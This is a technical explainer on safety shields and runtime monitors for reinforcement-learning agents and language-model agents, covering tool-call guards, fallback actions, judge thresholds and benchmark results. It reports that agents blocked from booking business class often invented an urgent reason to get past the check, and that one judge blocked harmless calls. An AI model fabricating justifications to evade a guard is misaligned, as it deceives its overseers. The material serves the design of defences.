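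The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. In a test with a robot and a moving obstacle on a 15 × 9 grid, only the version with three ranked actions and no penalty found the best route.

Both kinds of shield have *minimal interference*, which means that they block an action only if the abstraction allows the environment to respond in a way that leads to a violation whatever the agent does later. Any correct shield based on that abstraction would have to block the action too. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves that a post-shield keeps this property whichever safe replacement it uses.

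However, the shield's interference is minimal only relative to the model it was built from. If the real tank never loses more than half a litre a second, closing the valve at level 3 is safe, but a shield whose model allows for losses of up to one litre a second still forbids it.

### Does the agent still learn?

Many learning algorithms have been proved to approach the best possible behaviour in any *Markov decision process*, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Alshiekh and colleagues show that the environment and the shield together also form a Markov decision process, so the proofs still apply, under two conditions. First, the agent must be able to observe the shield's state, such as how long the valve has been closed. Second, when the shield has to pick a replacement action itself, it must always do so with the same probabilities,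 because otherwise the agent would be learning about an environment that kept changing.

The result doesn't help an algorithm that had no proof of convergence to begin with. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) argue that shields which reject actions offer no convergence guarantee in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network chooses the actions. Their alternative adjusts the probability of each action according to how safe it appears, and training can take this adjustment into account. But it weighs safety against reward and gives up the absolute guarantee of safety.

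Shields often speed up learning because the agent spends no time on disastrous actions. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive around a block. The car with a shield, which took two seconds to compute, never crashed and learned faster than the car without one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In a small maze game modelled on Pac-Man, the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first game onwards.

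Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can also slow learning, because an agent may need to explore unsafe states to understand its task. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that computes a shield from a model and a safety rule and passes it to the learner as a list of allowed actions. In one of its tests, the agent without a shield earned a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training.

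### A wrong model, or one that is too large

The guarantee assumes that the environment behaves as the abstraction permits. In the game, the agent wins any run that violates this assumption, just as any run outside a contract's assumption A counts as correct. For example, if a burst pipe drains three litres a second, the tank can run dry after the shield allows the valve to close at level 4. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that a shield needs some model of the environment, because nobody can tell which actions are safe in a state without knowing what they might lead to.

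The model also has to be small enough to compute with. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, reduce it by leaving out everything that matters only for reward. In Pac-Man, the remaining dots affect the score but not whether a ghost catches the player. Without them, one maze had about 10¹² states instead of 10⁵⁰. Even that was too many for a complete calculation, so they looked only ten steps ahead. For the largest maze this took about six hours on one processor core. These are the shares of games that the agent won during 300 training games:

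| Maze | Ghosts | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to keep the player from being surrounded. The property proved above no longer holds with a limited horizon, because an action can look safe for ten steps and still lead to a dead end at the eleventh. In the tank example, a dead end leads to a violation within three seconds, so a short horizon would be enough.

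Later methods can compute shields for larger environments. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle billions of states, though real applications may need far more. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits a problem into connected parts and computes their shields in parallel. Using only part of the safe set can also help. The guarantee still holds if every state in the smaller set has an action that stays inside it, but the shield then blocks more actions than necessary.

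### Accepting a small risk

If ghosts move at random, or wind can push a drone into a wall, there may be no action without risk. A *probabilistic shield* blocks actions that are too risky. For each action a, Jansen and colleagues compute r(a), the probability of disaster if the agent takes a and then makes the safest possible choices. If r* is the lowest such value in the current state, the shield allows a when

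δ · r(a) ≤ r*

where δ is a number from 0 to 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0 everything does. The safest action passes for every δ, so this shield always has an answer. The answer may still be dangerous, since it passes even if r* is 60%. And when some action carries no risk at all, any δ above zero blocks every action with even the slightest risk.

An absolute limit avoids both oddities but can leave the agent with no allowed action. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that allow an action if it keeps the risk over the next h steps at or below ε. Suppose ε is 5% and an action leads to a risk-free state 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it leads to a state where even the safest choices end in disaster 40% of the time. The action's risk is 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%, so the shield allows it. If the agent reaches the dangerous state, every action there exceeds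 the limit, so the designer has to define a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action.

In their own test, wind had a 5% chance of pushing a drone off course, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. With ε = 0, the drone took a long detour around a building and earned less reward. With ε at 3% or 5%, it learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or with a shield that forbade all risk.

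Small risks can also add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives an example in which an agent makes two decisions in a row, each between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. A final step adds an unavoidable 10% chance. If the limit for the whole run is 20%, one risky action is acceptable because the total risk is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, but two raise it to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. A shield with δ = 0.5 judges each decision separately and allows both risky actions.

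Heck and colleagues compared shields on simulated tasks. In one that involved managing a device's power use, a greedy agent without a shield reached a bad state with probability 47.9%. With a variant of the δ-shield, the probability was still 47.9%, even when the limit on total risk was 1%. Their own shield, which allows a new choice only after checking that the total risk stays within the limit, kept the probability at about 1%.

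They also proved that a shield with a limit strictly between 0 and 100% can't, in general, be both safe and minimally interfering. For example, suppose a coin flip sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal one, and the limit is 50%. An agent that takes the fatal door in only one of the rooms is within the limit. If the shield allows the fatal door in both rooms, an agent that always takes it is certain to die. If the shield blocks the fatal door in either room, it interferes with an agent that takes the fatal door only in that room and so was within the limit. The shield can't tell these agents apart because it observes only the room the agent is in, not what the agent would have done in the other.

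Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by making the agent decide before each step how much risk it may take in each possible next state. The agent starts with a *violation budget*, the total risk it may take, and divides it among those states. With a budget of 50%, it can assign 100% to the first room and 0% to the second, which averages 50%. If it then lands in the second room, the shield allows only the safe door. They prove that, under mild conditions, this shield allows every safe way of behaving and no unsafe one.

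Their method also handles an unknown model. It uses recorded data to compute a range for each transition probability, and the shield assumes the worst values in those ranges. The ranges contain the true values with a chosen level of confidence, so the safety guarantee holds with the same confidence. More data narrows the ranges, so the shield blocks less.

### States the agent can't observe exactly

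So far the shield has known the current state. With poor sensors, it can only track the set of states the system might be in. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2022) compute the safe set over these sets. After each action and observation, the shield updates its set of possible states. To do this, it needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

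A set of states can be hopeless even if each state in it is safe. Suppose the tank's valve has been open for a while and a faulty gauge gives the same reading at level 3 and at level 98. The valve has to stay open at level 3 and close at level 98, so no single action is safe in both states.

### Continuous spaces and realizability

A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so removing states one round at a time may never finish. Dividing the space into cells, as with the water level, makes the problem finite but loses detail. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses such a grid and estimates the safe set from data.

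Kim, Corsi and colleagues keep the continuous values in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their shield searches for an action that satisfies a list of rules, so someone must check separately that one always exists. They call the rules *realizable* if, for every possible observation and every history the shield may have stored, some action satisfies them all. For rules about continuous values over time, a program checking this may run forever. They therefore restrict the rules to a class for which the check always finishes, and run the check before the robot starts.

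In one example, a robot has to reach a target in an unknown room, using laser sensors that measure distances in a fixed number of directions. One group of rules prevents collisions. These rules always allow at least one action, because the robot can stand still. But a robot that stands still or rocks back and forth never reaches the target, so a second group of rules forbids repeating an action in the same place within a certain time. Together, the two groups can rule out every action, including standing still, and leave the shield with nothing to return.

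How often the shield runs out of options depends on how many recent actions it remembers and how finely it distinguishes between them. With a memory of 100 actions and a coarse division of the possible actions, it ran out in 336 of 500 test runs. With a much finer division, it never did. Yet the check proved that even this version was unrealizable, meaning that it would have no options left in some situation. Zero failures in 500 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

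Kim and colleagues used a version that passed the check for their main tests, with 500 runs per setting. One of the agents was fully trained. Another was the same agent without its laser data, so that it drove blind:

| | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Both, choosing the closest safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent reached the target | 87% | 87% | 90% | 92% |
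| Trained agent collided | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blind agent reached the target | 22% | 40% | 47% | 69% |
| Blind agent collided | 78% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

The collision rules alone turned many of the blind agent's crashes into runs in which it moved back and forth until time ran out. The loop rules helped it escape this back-and-forth movement. In the last column, the shield chose the safe action whose turning speed was closest to the agent's proposal, and the success rate rose again.

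The remaining 1% of collisions happened because the lasers cover only certain directions, so an obstacle can sit in a gap between them. Kim and colleagues say more lasers would prevent these crashes. The realizability proof doesn't rule them out because it guarantees only that some action satisfies the rules, and the rules mention only the distances the lasers measure.

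## Is a validate-and-retry layer a shield?

A validate-and-retry layer usually isn't a shield. Both check another system's choices and reject bad ones before they take effect, but a shield always has a safe action to use after a rejection, whereas a retry layer may end up with nothing to return.

| | Typical retry layer | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | checks the reply itself | checks every state the action could lead to |
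| After a rejection | asks the model again | uses a safe action instead |
| Is there always an answer? | no, the attempts may run out | yes, from every state in the safe set |
| Model of the environment | not needed | needed, and it must cover everything the environment can do |

Look-ahead matters when an acceptable action now can leave no acceptable action for later.

When a retry layer rejects an output, it depends on the model to propose another. In *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the guard returns feedback on a blocked action and the agent proposes another from the same state. A shield can instead substitute a safe action. Sankar and colleagues contrast this substitution with their tool-call guard, which searches for a permitted edit of the agent's call.

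A shield always has an answer because its designers compute the safe set before the system starts.

That calculation needs a model of the environment. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that methods with hard safety guarantees don't apply where no such model is available.

### A dead end

Suppose a language-model agent has 500 dollars to book a trip and must not leave the traveller stranded. The cheapest ticket home costs 150 dollars. The agent proposes a non-refundable outbound ticket for 400 dollars, and a validator that checks only the remaining budget accepts it. Once the traveller has flown out, only 100 dollars remain, so the validator correctly rejects every ticket home the agent proposes. Neither more retries nor a better model can help at that point, because no valid proposal exists.

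A shield treats "away from home with less than 150 dollars" as a state to avoid. An outbound ticket at price p leaves 500 − p dollars, so the shield requires 500 − p ≥ 150 and rejects any outbound ticket above 350. It applies the same reasoning to everything else the agent buys:

| Situation | Budget validator accepts | Shield accepts |
|---|---|---|
| At home with 500 dollars | outbound tickets up to 500 | outbound tickets up to 350 |
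| Away with 200 dollars | any purchase up to 200 | return tickets up to 200, other purchases up to 50 |
| Away with 100 dollars | any purchase up to 100, which rules out every return ticket | this situation never arises |

The 350-dollar limit depends on the shield's model of fares. If the cheapest return ticket could rise to 220 dollars before the agent buys it, the limit has to be 280 dollars. If fares have no upper bound, no separate outbound ticket is safe, and the shield can allow only outbound and return tickets bought together. Even then, an airline might still cancel the flight home. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often weaken the requirement in such cases, so that harm the agent can't avoid because of others' actions doesn't count as a violation.

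The example also shows that a fallback can be safe in one state and harmful in another. If the agent runs out of attempts, booking nothing does no harm while the traveller is at home, but it leaves a traveller who is abroad with 100 dollars stranded, even if the agent returns an honest error message.

### What a monitor can enforce

Security researchers have worked out which rules a monitor can enforce on a program it doesn't trust. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, set two requirements. An enforcer is *sound* if everything it lets through obeys the rule. It is *transparent* if it preserves the meaning of every run that already obeys the rule. If σ is the sequence of actions the program attempts, τ is the sequence the monitor lets through and P is the rule, then every σ must satisfy

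P(τ), and if P(σ) then τ ≅ σ

where ≅ means "has the same meaning as". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that blocks everything is sound for any rule that permits inactivity. The budget validator is both sound and transparent for the rule "never spend more than 500 dollars". It fails the traveller because that rule is too weak.

The simplest monitor, a halting monitor, either allows the next action or halts the program. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A halting monitor has no information about future actions, so it has to stop a run at the first violation, even if later actions would have corrected it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), add the conditions that a program must be able to decide whether a finite run satisfies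 the property, and that a run with no actions must satisfy it.

In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except serving that customer, but it can't make the seller serve. Likewise, a halting monitor can't enforce "everyone who flies out eventually flies home", but it can enforce "nobody is ever away with less than the fare home", which is the rule behind the 350-dollar limit. The shield's look-ahead replaces a requirement about the future with a condition that code can check before each purchase.

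Schneider also considered a monitor that notifies the program of a bad step so that the program can try another, as a retry layer does. If the monitor can already halt the program, adding this option doesn't let it enforce any more rules, so retries can help the program make progress but can't guarantee additional safety properties. The layer must still be able to halt the program, because sometimes no further step is acceptable, and a monitor that could only notify the program would enforce fewer rules.

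A halting monitor can't enforce some safety properties because events outside the program continue after it stops. For example, "the traveller is home by Sunday" is a deadline, which makes it a safety property, but the deadline still passes if the monitor halts the agent on Saturday. Schneider makes this point about time limits on access to a resource, and Basin et al. (2012) state more generally that Schneider's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for enforceability. A shield can enforce some deadlines because it can act. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes.

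An *edit automaton* is a monitor that can also suppress actions and insert new ones. It could hold back the 400-dollar outbound purchase until the agent has chosen a return ticket, then make both purchases if they fit the budget. If the agent finds no affordable return, the monitor never buys the outbound ticket, and the traveller keeps the 500 dollars.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce rules called *renewal properties*, subject to the same two conditions as for halting monitors. Under such a rule, an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are valid. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. For example, "every outbound ticket has a matching return" is a renewal property if the agent books one trip at a time, because the run is valid after each completed pair. If the agent always buys the next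 traveller's outbound ticket before the previous traveller's return, the tickets may never all match at once. A monitor that has to preserve the order of purchases would then hold them back forever.

A monitor that inserts an action risks duplicating one the agent takes later. In an example from *Edit Automata*, a passenger boards a San Francisco cable car and the monitor inserts the action of showing the driver a ticket. If she also shows it later, showing it twice does no harm. But if a monitor bought a return ticket whenever the agent bought an outbound one, and the agent then bought a return as well, the traveller would have paid for two.

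Holding back an action works only if the program can continue without its result. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide not to send it. The same problem arises when an agent needs a booking reference before its next step.

In *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, Ligatti and Reddy (2010) describe mandatory results automata, which are monitors that must respond to each action a program requests before the program continues. The monitor can pass the action on, carry out a different one, or return a result of its own to the program. It can also change an action's result before the program receives it. In one example, the monitor removes hidden files from a directory listing before an untrusted program receives it. In another, it responds to a shutdown request by asking the user for confirmation.

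These monitors are more powerful than halting monitors but less powerful than edit automata, because they can't wait to see the program's later requests before deciding. Their rules can also require a response. In the directory example, a monitor that receives the request and does nothing breaks the rule. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) shows that these monitors can enforce every safety policy and some liveness policies.

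This model fits a layer around tool calls well, since a language-model agent usually waits for each tool's result. The monitor can return a denial message as that result. The refund layer also has to return a result to a waiting program, but in that case a trusted program is waiting on an untrusted language model.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies enforcement theory to language-model agents whose actions can't be undone. It proves that a gate in front of those actions can enforce only safety properties, even if its checks are perfectly accurate. An edit automaton can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate can't, because if it lets the payment through, the confirmation may never arrive, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with runs that would have been valid. Ray's class of enforceable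 properties is narrower than Reddy's because Ray's rules cover only effects on the outside world, not the monitor's answers to the program.

Ray also proves that letting a gate substitute actions doesn't enlarge the class of rules it can enforce. This suggests that a shield doesn't need substitutes when blocking can't cause harm, which the proof assumes by treating a blocked action as having no effect. The refund limits fit this assumption, since paying nothing never exceeds them. But the shield does need a substitute when a water tank is running dry or a traveller is stuck abroad, because blocking an action can then cause harm.

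Soundness and transparency do little to determine which fallback to choose. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) points out that ordinary transparency restricts only how a monitor treats systems that obey the rule. A refund layer that refused all refunds after one bad reply would still be sound and transparent. The paper introduces a stronger requirement, *eventual transparency*, which also limits how a monitor may treat a system that has misbehaved.

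### Shields that resample

Some shields also try again after an unsafe action. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) name two common ways to replace such an action, which are to use a fallback controller or to sample possible actions until one is safe.

The sampling method works only if the shield can tell whether an action is safe, including its later consequences, the current state has at least one safe action, and the sampling can find it. In the version Krasowski and colleagues describe, the shield draws uniformly at random from the verified safe actions. The water tank has only two valve settings, so a shield there could try both.

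A retry layer gets its proposals from the language model instead. If the model proposes the 400-dollar ticket every time, the layer will never find a 300-dollar one, even if the airline sells it. Code that searched the airline's list of fares for a ticket at 350 dollars or less would be closer to what these shields do.

Krasowski and colleagues consider a failsafe controller the only feasible option when working out the set of safe actions takes too long. They compared several ways of correcting actions on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor. Every method kept the system safe, and replacing unsafe actions gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms.

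A safe replacement may not advance the task. Jin and colleagues warn that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment can leave a robot moving back and forth at the edge of the safe set, or stuck in one place. The travel shield could likewise reject expensive tickets forever, leaving the traveller without a ticket.

### When a retry layer becomes a shield

A retry layer becomes a shield if it meets two conditions. Its check must look far enough ahead to accept an action only when every state that could follow is in the safe set. The layer must also have a safe substitute action for every state the system can reach, and code must be able to carry it out without the model.

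```
function choose_action(state):
    for attempt in 1 .. BUDGET:
        action = ask_model(state)
        if all_next_states(state, action) are in SAFE_SET:
            return action
    return safe_action[state]
```

If the run starts in the safe set, it stays there, because both `return` lines return actions that lead only to states in the set. This holds for any finite retry budget, including zero, and under demonic choice. The budget affects only how often the program can use the model's own proposal.

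For the travel agent, the substitute at home is to book nothing, and the substitute abroad is to buy the cheapest return ticket. For the refund limits, the substitute is always to pay nothing. The refund layer therefore already works as a simple shield for those limits, if it counts earlier refunds and the payment code can accept a "no payment" result.

The state can also change while the layer is waiting for the model. The tank's shield has to choose a valve setting every second, so the tank might have overflowed by the end of three ten-second model calls. Fares can rise during retries too. The layer should therefore treat waiting as an action, and stop retrying while the substitute is still safe.

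### Where the comparison breaks down

A shield for the tank chooses between two valve settings, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of 20 tokens, so no program can list the safe ones. Some shields choose the safe action closest to the agent's proposal, but Krasowski and colleagues note that discrete actions may have no suitable measure of distance. Even for numbers, the closest safe value can be wrong. If the shop owes 20 dollars and the model proposes a refund of 80, such a shield would cut the refund to the limit of 60. Tool calls with a few well-defined fields are easier to shield than free text, since a field such as a refund from 0 to 60 dollars has only 6,001 possible values in cents.

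Rules about meaning are also hard to check. Code can enforce a daily transfer limit by adding up the day's transfers, but enforcing "never email personal information to an unapproved address" requires a judge that recognises personal information, and the judge will make mistakes. Ray tested 23 language-model judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, using a statistical method to set each judge's threshold so that it would miss at most a chosen share of attacks. With a 5% limit, the resulting thresholds made every judge block everything. With a 10% limit, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of ordinary instructions. The small sample partly explains these results. Ray set the thresholds on half of the attacks at a time, and 17 or 18 examples are too few for this method to certify a 5% limit, even if the judge catches them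 all.

Some rules, such as "the refund must not depend on the customer's name", compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Schneider shows that halting monitors can't enforce such rules exactly, because they observe only one run at a time.

The model's reaction to a rejection doesn't affect safety if the check is exact, but it does if the judge is fallible, because each new proposal is another chance for a bad action to get through. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and whose judges have the same error rates. After a rejection, one stops and the other proposes a new violation, and tests without the gate can't reveal this difference.

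Ray also ran a small agent 949 times without a gate and 949 times with each of two gates. The stricter gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The more lenient gate blocked 12% of calls, and 30 attacks still succeeded, a reduction that could be due to chance. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the lenient gate and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray concludes that blocking changes what an agent does next, but some of these differences could also be random if the agent sampled its replies.

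A shield for a single text answer may have no later states to protect. Krasowski and colleagues note that the last state in a run of fixed length doesn't need a safe next action. If a program sends one answer and stops, the shield doesn't need to look ahead, only to check the answer and have a safe default.

A conversation does have later states. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) argue that harm in education or therapy often builds up over many messages, each acceptable by itself. A tutor may drift into explanations that are too advanced, or a support agent may miss signs of danger that build up over several turns. They propose defining a safe set of conversation states, as roboticists do for positions and speeds. But their system offers no absolute guarantee, because it can't determine the state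 of a conversation with certainty and because social norms are hard to turn into rules that a program can check.

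## How have shields been built for language-model agents?

Most shields for language-model agents check tool calls, whose names and arguments code can read, rather than judging the whole conversation. Their rules restrict the order of calls and the values allowed in them. The shields differ mainly in how they respond to a call that breaks a rule and in what they do if the agent never produces an acceptable one.

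In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) built an early shield for robots controlled by a language model. They had GPT-4 translate English rules such as "never pick up phone" into linear temporal logic, then compiled the result into an automaton that tracks the robot's actions. When the model proposes an action that breaks a rule, the shield rejects it, adds an explanation to the prompt and prompts the model for another. If the task contradicts the rules, the robot should stop. In three tests of such tasks, it stopped without entering an unsafe state, while two comparison agents broke the rules to finish the task. In simulated household tasks, the robot never broke a rule when experts had checked the formulas. When the rules were only included in the prompt, between 54% and 62% of runs were safe.

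In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) introduced a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule, triggered when a robot is about to pour a liquid, stops the run if the target isn't on a list of things that may get wet. Other possible responses are to ask the user, carry out a prepared action, or have the model examine and correct its own plan. The prepared action works like the substitute action in a reinforcement-learning shield, whereas self-correction relies on the model again. With the rules in place, the agent no longer completed any hazardous tasks in a simulated household, and its success rate on harmless tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the dangers in the test, so the result doesn't show how well the rules would catch unfamiliar dangers.

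### From a written manual to a game

Companies usually write their rules as manuals for people. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns such manuals into shields. In its main example, a business-travel manual requires checking the distance before booking, forbids flights of less than 500 km, and allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is left. A traveller asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago without giving an urgent reason.

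In simplified form, the rules about the order of calls become:

```
¬(train ∨ flight) W distance_checked
G(under_500_km → G ¬flight)
F(train_confirmed ∨ flight_confirmed)
```

W means "weak until", so the agent may not book before it checks the distance, and may never book if it never checks. F means "eventually". Without the third line, an agent could check the distance, book nothing and still comply. MENTOR calls a requirement of this kind an *open duty* until the agent fulfils it. The shield tracks each route separately, so checking the distance to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal.

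Three language-model agents do the translation. One writes the formulas, another writes example runs and labels each as compliant or not, and a program looks for disagreements between the two. The third agent settles any that remain after revision. MENTOR then compiles the formulas into a game between the agent and its environment, much like the one for the water tank. At each point in the game, it marks some tools as *unsafe* and some as *progressing*, meaning they help fulfil an open duty. The agent may use any tool that isn't unsafe, so it can decide when to fulfil its duties. The call that ends the task, `done`, is unsafe while a duty is open.

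The game covers only the choice of tool. For the tool's arguments, MENTOR uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. If the agent tries to book business class for the Chicago trip, the solver can find a permitted version of the same call with economy class instead.

The shield also needs facts that appear only in ordinary text. A separate language model, the *labeller*, reads the traveller's request and records the origin, the destination, the class and whether the trip is urgent. It also reads free-text tool results and assigns each a label from a fixed list, such as "500 km or more".

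### Giving advice or changing token probabilities

MENTOR can deliver its decisions in two ways. One is the *prompt shield*, which sends the agent text. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the shield blocks the call and sends back the rule the agent broke and the exact call to make first, `check_distance(origin="Toronto", destination="Chicago")`. After a permitted call, it sends a reminder of any open duties.

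The *token shield* also changes the model's probabilities while it writes a call, which requires access to those probabilities. If p(t) is the probability of the next token t, the shield replaces it with

- 0, if t can lead only to unsafe calls
- p(t) + η·b, if t continues a progressing call
- p(t), in all other cases

and then rescales the results to add up to one. Anand and colleagues set η to 0.5. The counter b starts at 1 and grows with every step in which the agent doesn't make the progressing call.

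Suppose the next token decides the tool, and the model gives a booking tool probability 0.90, the distance check 0.06 and another permitted tool 0.04. Masking the booking tool alone would raise the distance check's probability to 60%. The boost raises it to 0.56 / 0.60, or 93%. If the agent still picks the other tool, b rises to 2, and the distance check's probability is 96% the next time.

With these settings, a token that continues a progressing call has a probability of at least 0.5 / 1.5, or one third, however low the model's own probability for it. But this minimum applies only while the model is writing a call, and the call can still have wrong arguments or fail when it runs. The shield also checks the finished call, because two arguments can each be allowed while their combination is forbidden.

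Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted the share of tasks that succeeded all five times. This is a strict measure: an agent that succeeds on 80% of its runs of a task will succeed five times in a row only a third of the time. The results on AgentOrca, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, were:

| Agent | Bank: no shield | Prompt shield | Token shield | Healthcare: no shield | Prompt shield | Token shield |
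|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 76% | 43% | 0% | 85% | 59% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37% | 80% | 63% | 23% | 92% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33% | 80% | 67% | 15% | 82% | 74% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 82% | 90% | 84% | 87% | 92% | 90% |

The small models gained most. Commercial models also improved on MANTRA, a second benchmark. On the airline tasks, the prompt shield raised GPT-5.4 mini from 34% to 61% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 55% to 64%. On the retail tasks, Haiku rose only from 23% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

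The token shield works better than the prompt shield when a model ignores advice. In one MANTRA task, the agent has to treat a patient who lacks magnesium, but must check the food inventory before handing over any food. Llama 3.1 tried to give the patient milk. The prompt shield blocked the call and named the inventory check, but Llama repeated the blocked call, tried other tools and never made the check. The token shield prevented Llama from writing the food call before checking the inventory, so it made the check, found cheese and treated the patient. Across that group of tasks, Llama succeeded in all five attempts on 9% of tasks with the prompt shield and 42% with the token shield.

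### What happens when a shield only blocks

Anand and colleagues found that agents often stall when a guard blocks calls without suggesting an alternative. They ran the business-class task 20 times with AgentSpec rules generated by their own translation process. The rules blocked the business-class booking in 13 runs, and in five of those the agent never booked a flight. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as judge, did worse on another airline task. It blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it misclassified each one as needing the user's confirmation.

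DynaGuard's failure is weak evidence for the value of advice, because its judge was mistaken and advice about the real rules would not have satisfied it. The other comparisons change the rules or the type of guard along with the advice, so they don't isolate its effect either. The LeanGuard experiments varied only the feedback. Agents that received it repeated themselves less but completed only slightly more tasks. MENTOR's advice is more specific than LeanGuard's hints because it names a complete call, which may partly explain MENTOR's larger gains.

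Blocking an action can also lead agents to invent a reason for it. When the booking tool rejected business class with a message that it required an urgent need, unshielded agents often made one up. DynaGuard blocked the invented reason in ten runs and let it through in two. Under MENTOR, an agent tried this in one run, and the shield blocked it because the reason had to come from the traveller's request.

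MENTOR doesn't guarantee that the agent will fulfil its duties. On MANTRA, an agent may make 40 calls, and after 25 the shield stops refusing `done`, even if duties are still open. Some such limit is necessary. If economy is sold out, no train runs and the trip isn't urgent, no permitted call can complete the booking, and without the limit the shield would refuse `done` until the calls ran out. Anand and colleagues note that if the manual allows the agent to skip a duty under some condition, the formula has to include that condition, as in F(booked ∨ no_seats). With that formula, an agent that finds no seats can end the task without breaking a rule.

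### Checking a call while the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which differs in how it handles the case where no permitted call arrives. Its rules use words such as Before and After. One retail rule lets the agent read an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email and that customer owns the order. Rules can also query the shop's database directly, for example to check that a refund goes back to the original payment method.

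With a model whose token probabilities are available, Agent-C works as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If one has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes that argument and the model writes it again.
3. When the call is complete, an SMT solver checks it against the rules and everything the agent has done so far.
4. If the call fails, Agent-C deletes everything back to the tool name and the model starts again.

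If τ is the run so far, e the proposed call and Ψ the rules, the call passes exactly when

(τ followed by e) ∧ Ψ is satisfiable

which means that at least one possible continuation satisfies all the rules. If the solver reaches no verdict in time, the call doesn't pass, so the check is fail-closed.

Commercial providers don't reveal all token probabilities, so for their models Agent-C has to discard the whole call and prompt again. The algorithm Kamath and colleagues describe reuses the same prompt. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature 0, where the same prompt often gives the same reply, so these retries probably added little. On Qwen3-8B, deleting part of a call instead of all of it raised the share of retail tasks completed from 36.5% to 42.1% and cut the tokens Agent-C discarded per request from about 257 to 18.

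When the attempts run out, Agent-C calls its own tool, `emit_error`. This tool changes nothing and returns a message with possible reasons for the failure, which the model receives before its next attempt. No rule mentions the tool, so calling it can't break one. Like "off" in the hardware example, it is a harmless output that is always available.

When the model stops calling tools and writes a final message, the solver checks whether the run may end at that point. If it may, the customer receives the message. If a required call is still missing, Agent-C discards the message and ends the session with a separate error result.

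Kamath and colleagues proved that every call Agent-C returns keeps the run compliant, and that every session that ends normally satisfies all the rules. The second theorem doesn't cover sessions that end in the error result. No theorem guarantees progress. The design doesn't limit the number of consecutive `emit_error` calls, so under demonic (worst-case) choice a session could consist entirely of them.

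They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers. In this table, a task counts as completed only if the agent also obeyed the rules:

| Tasks and agent | Obeyed the rules: without → with Agent-C | Completed the task: without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
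| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
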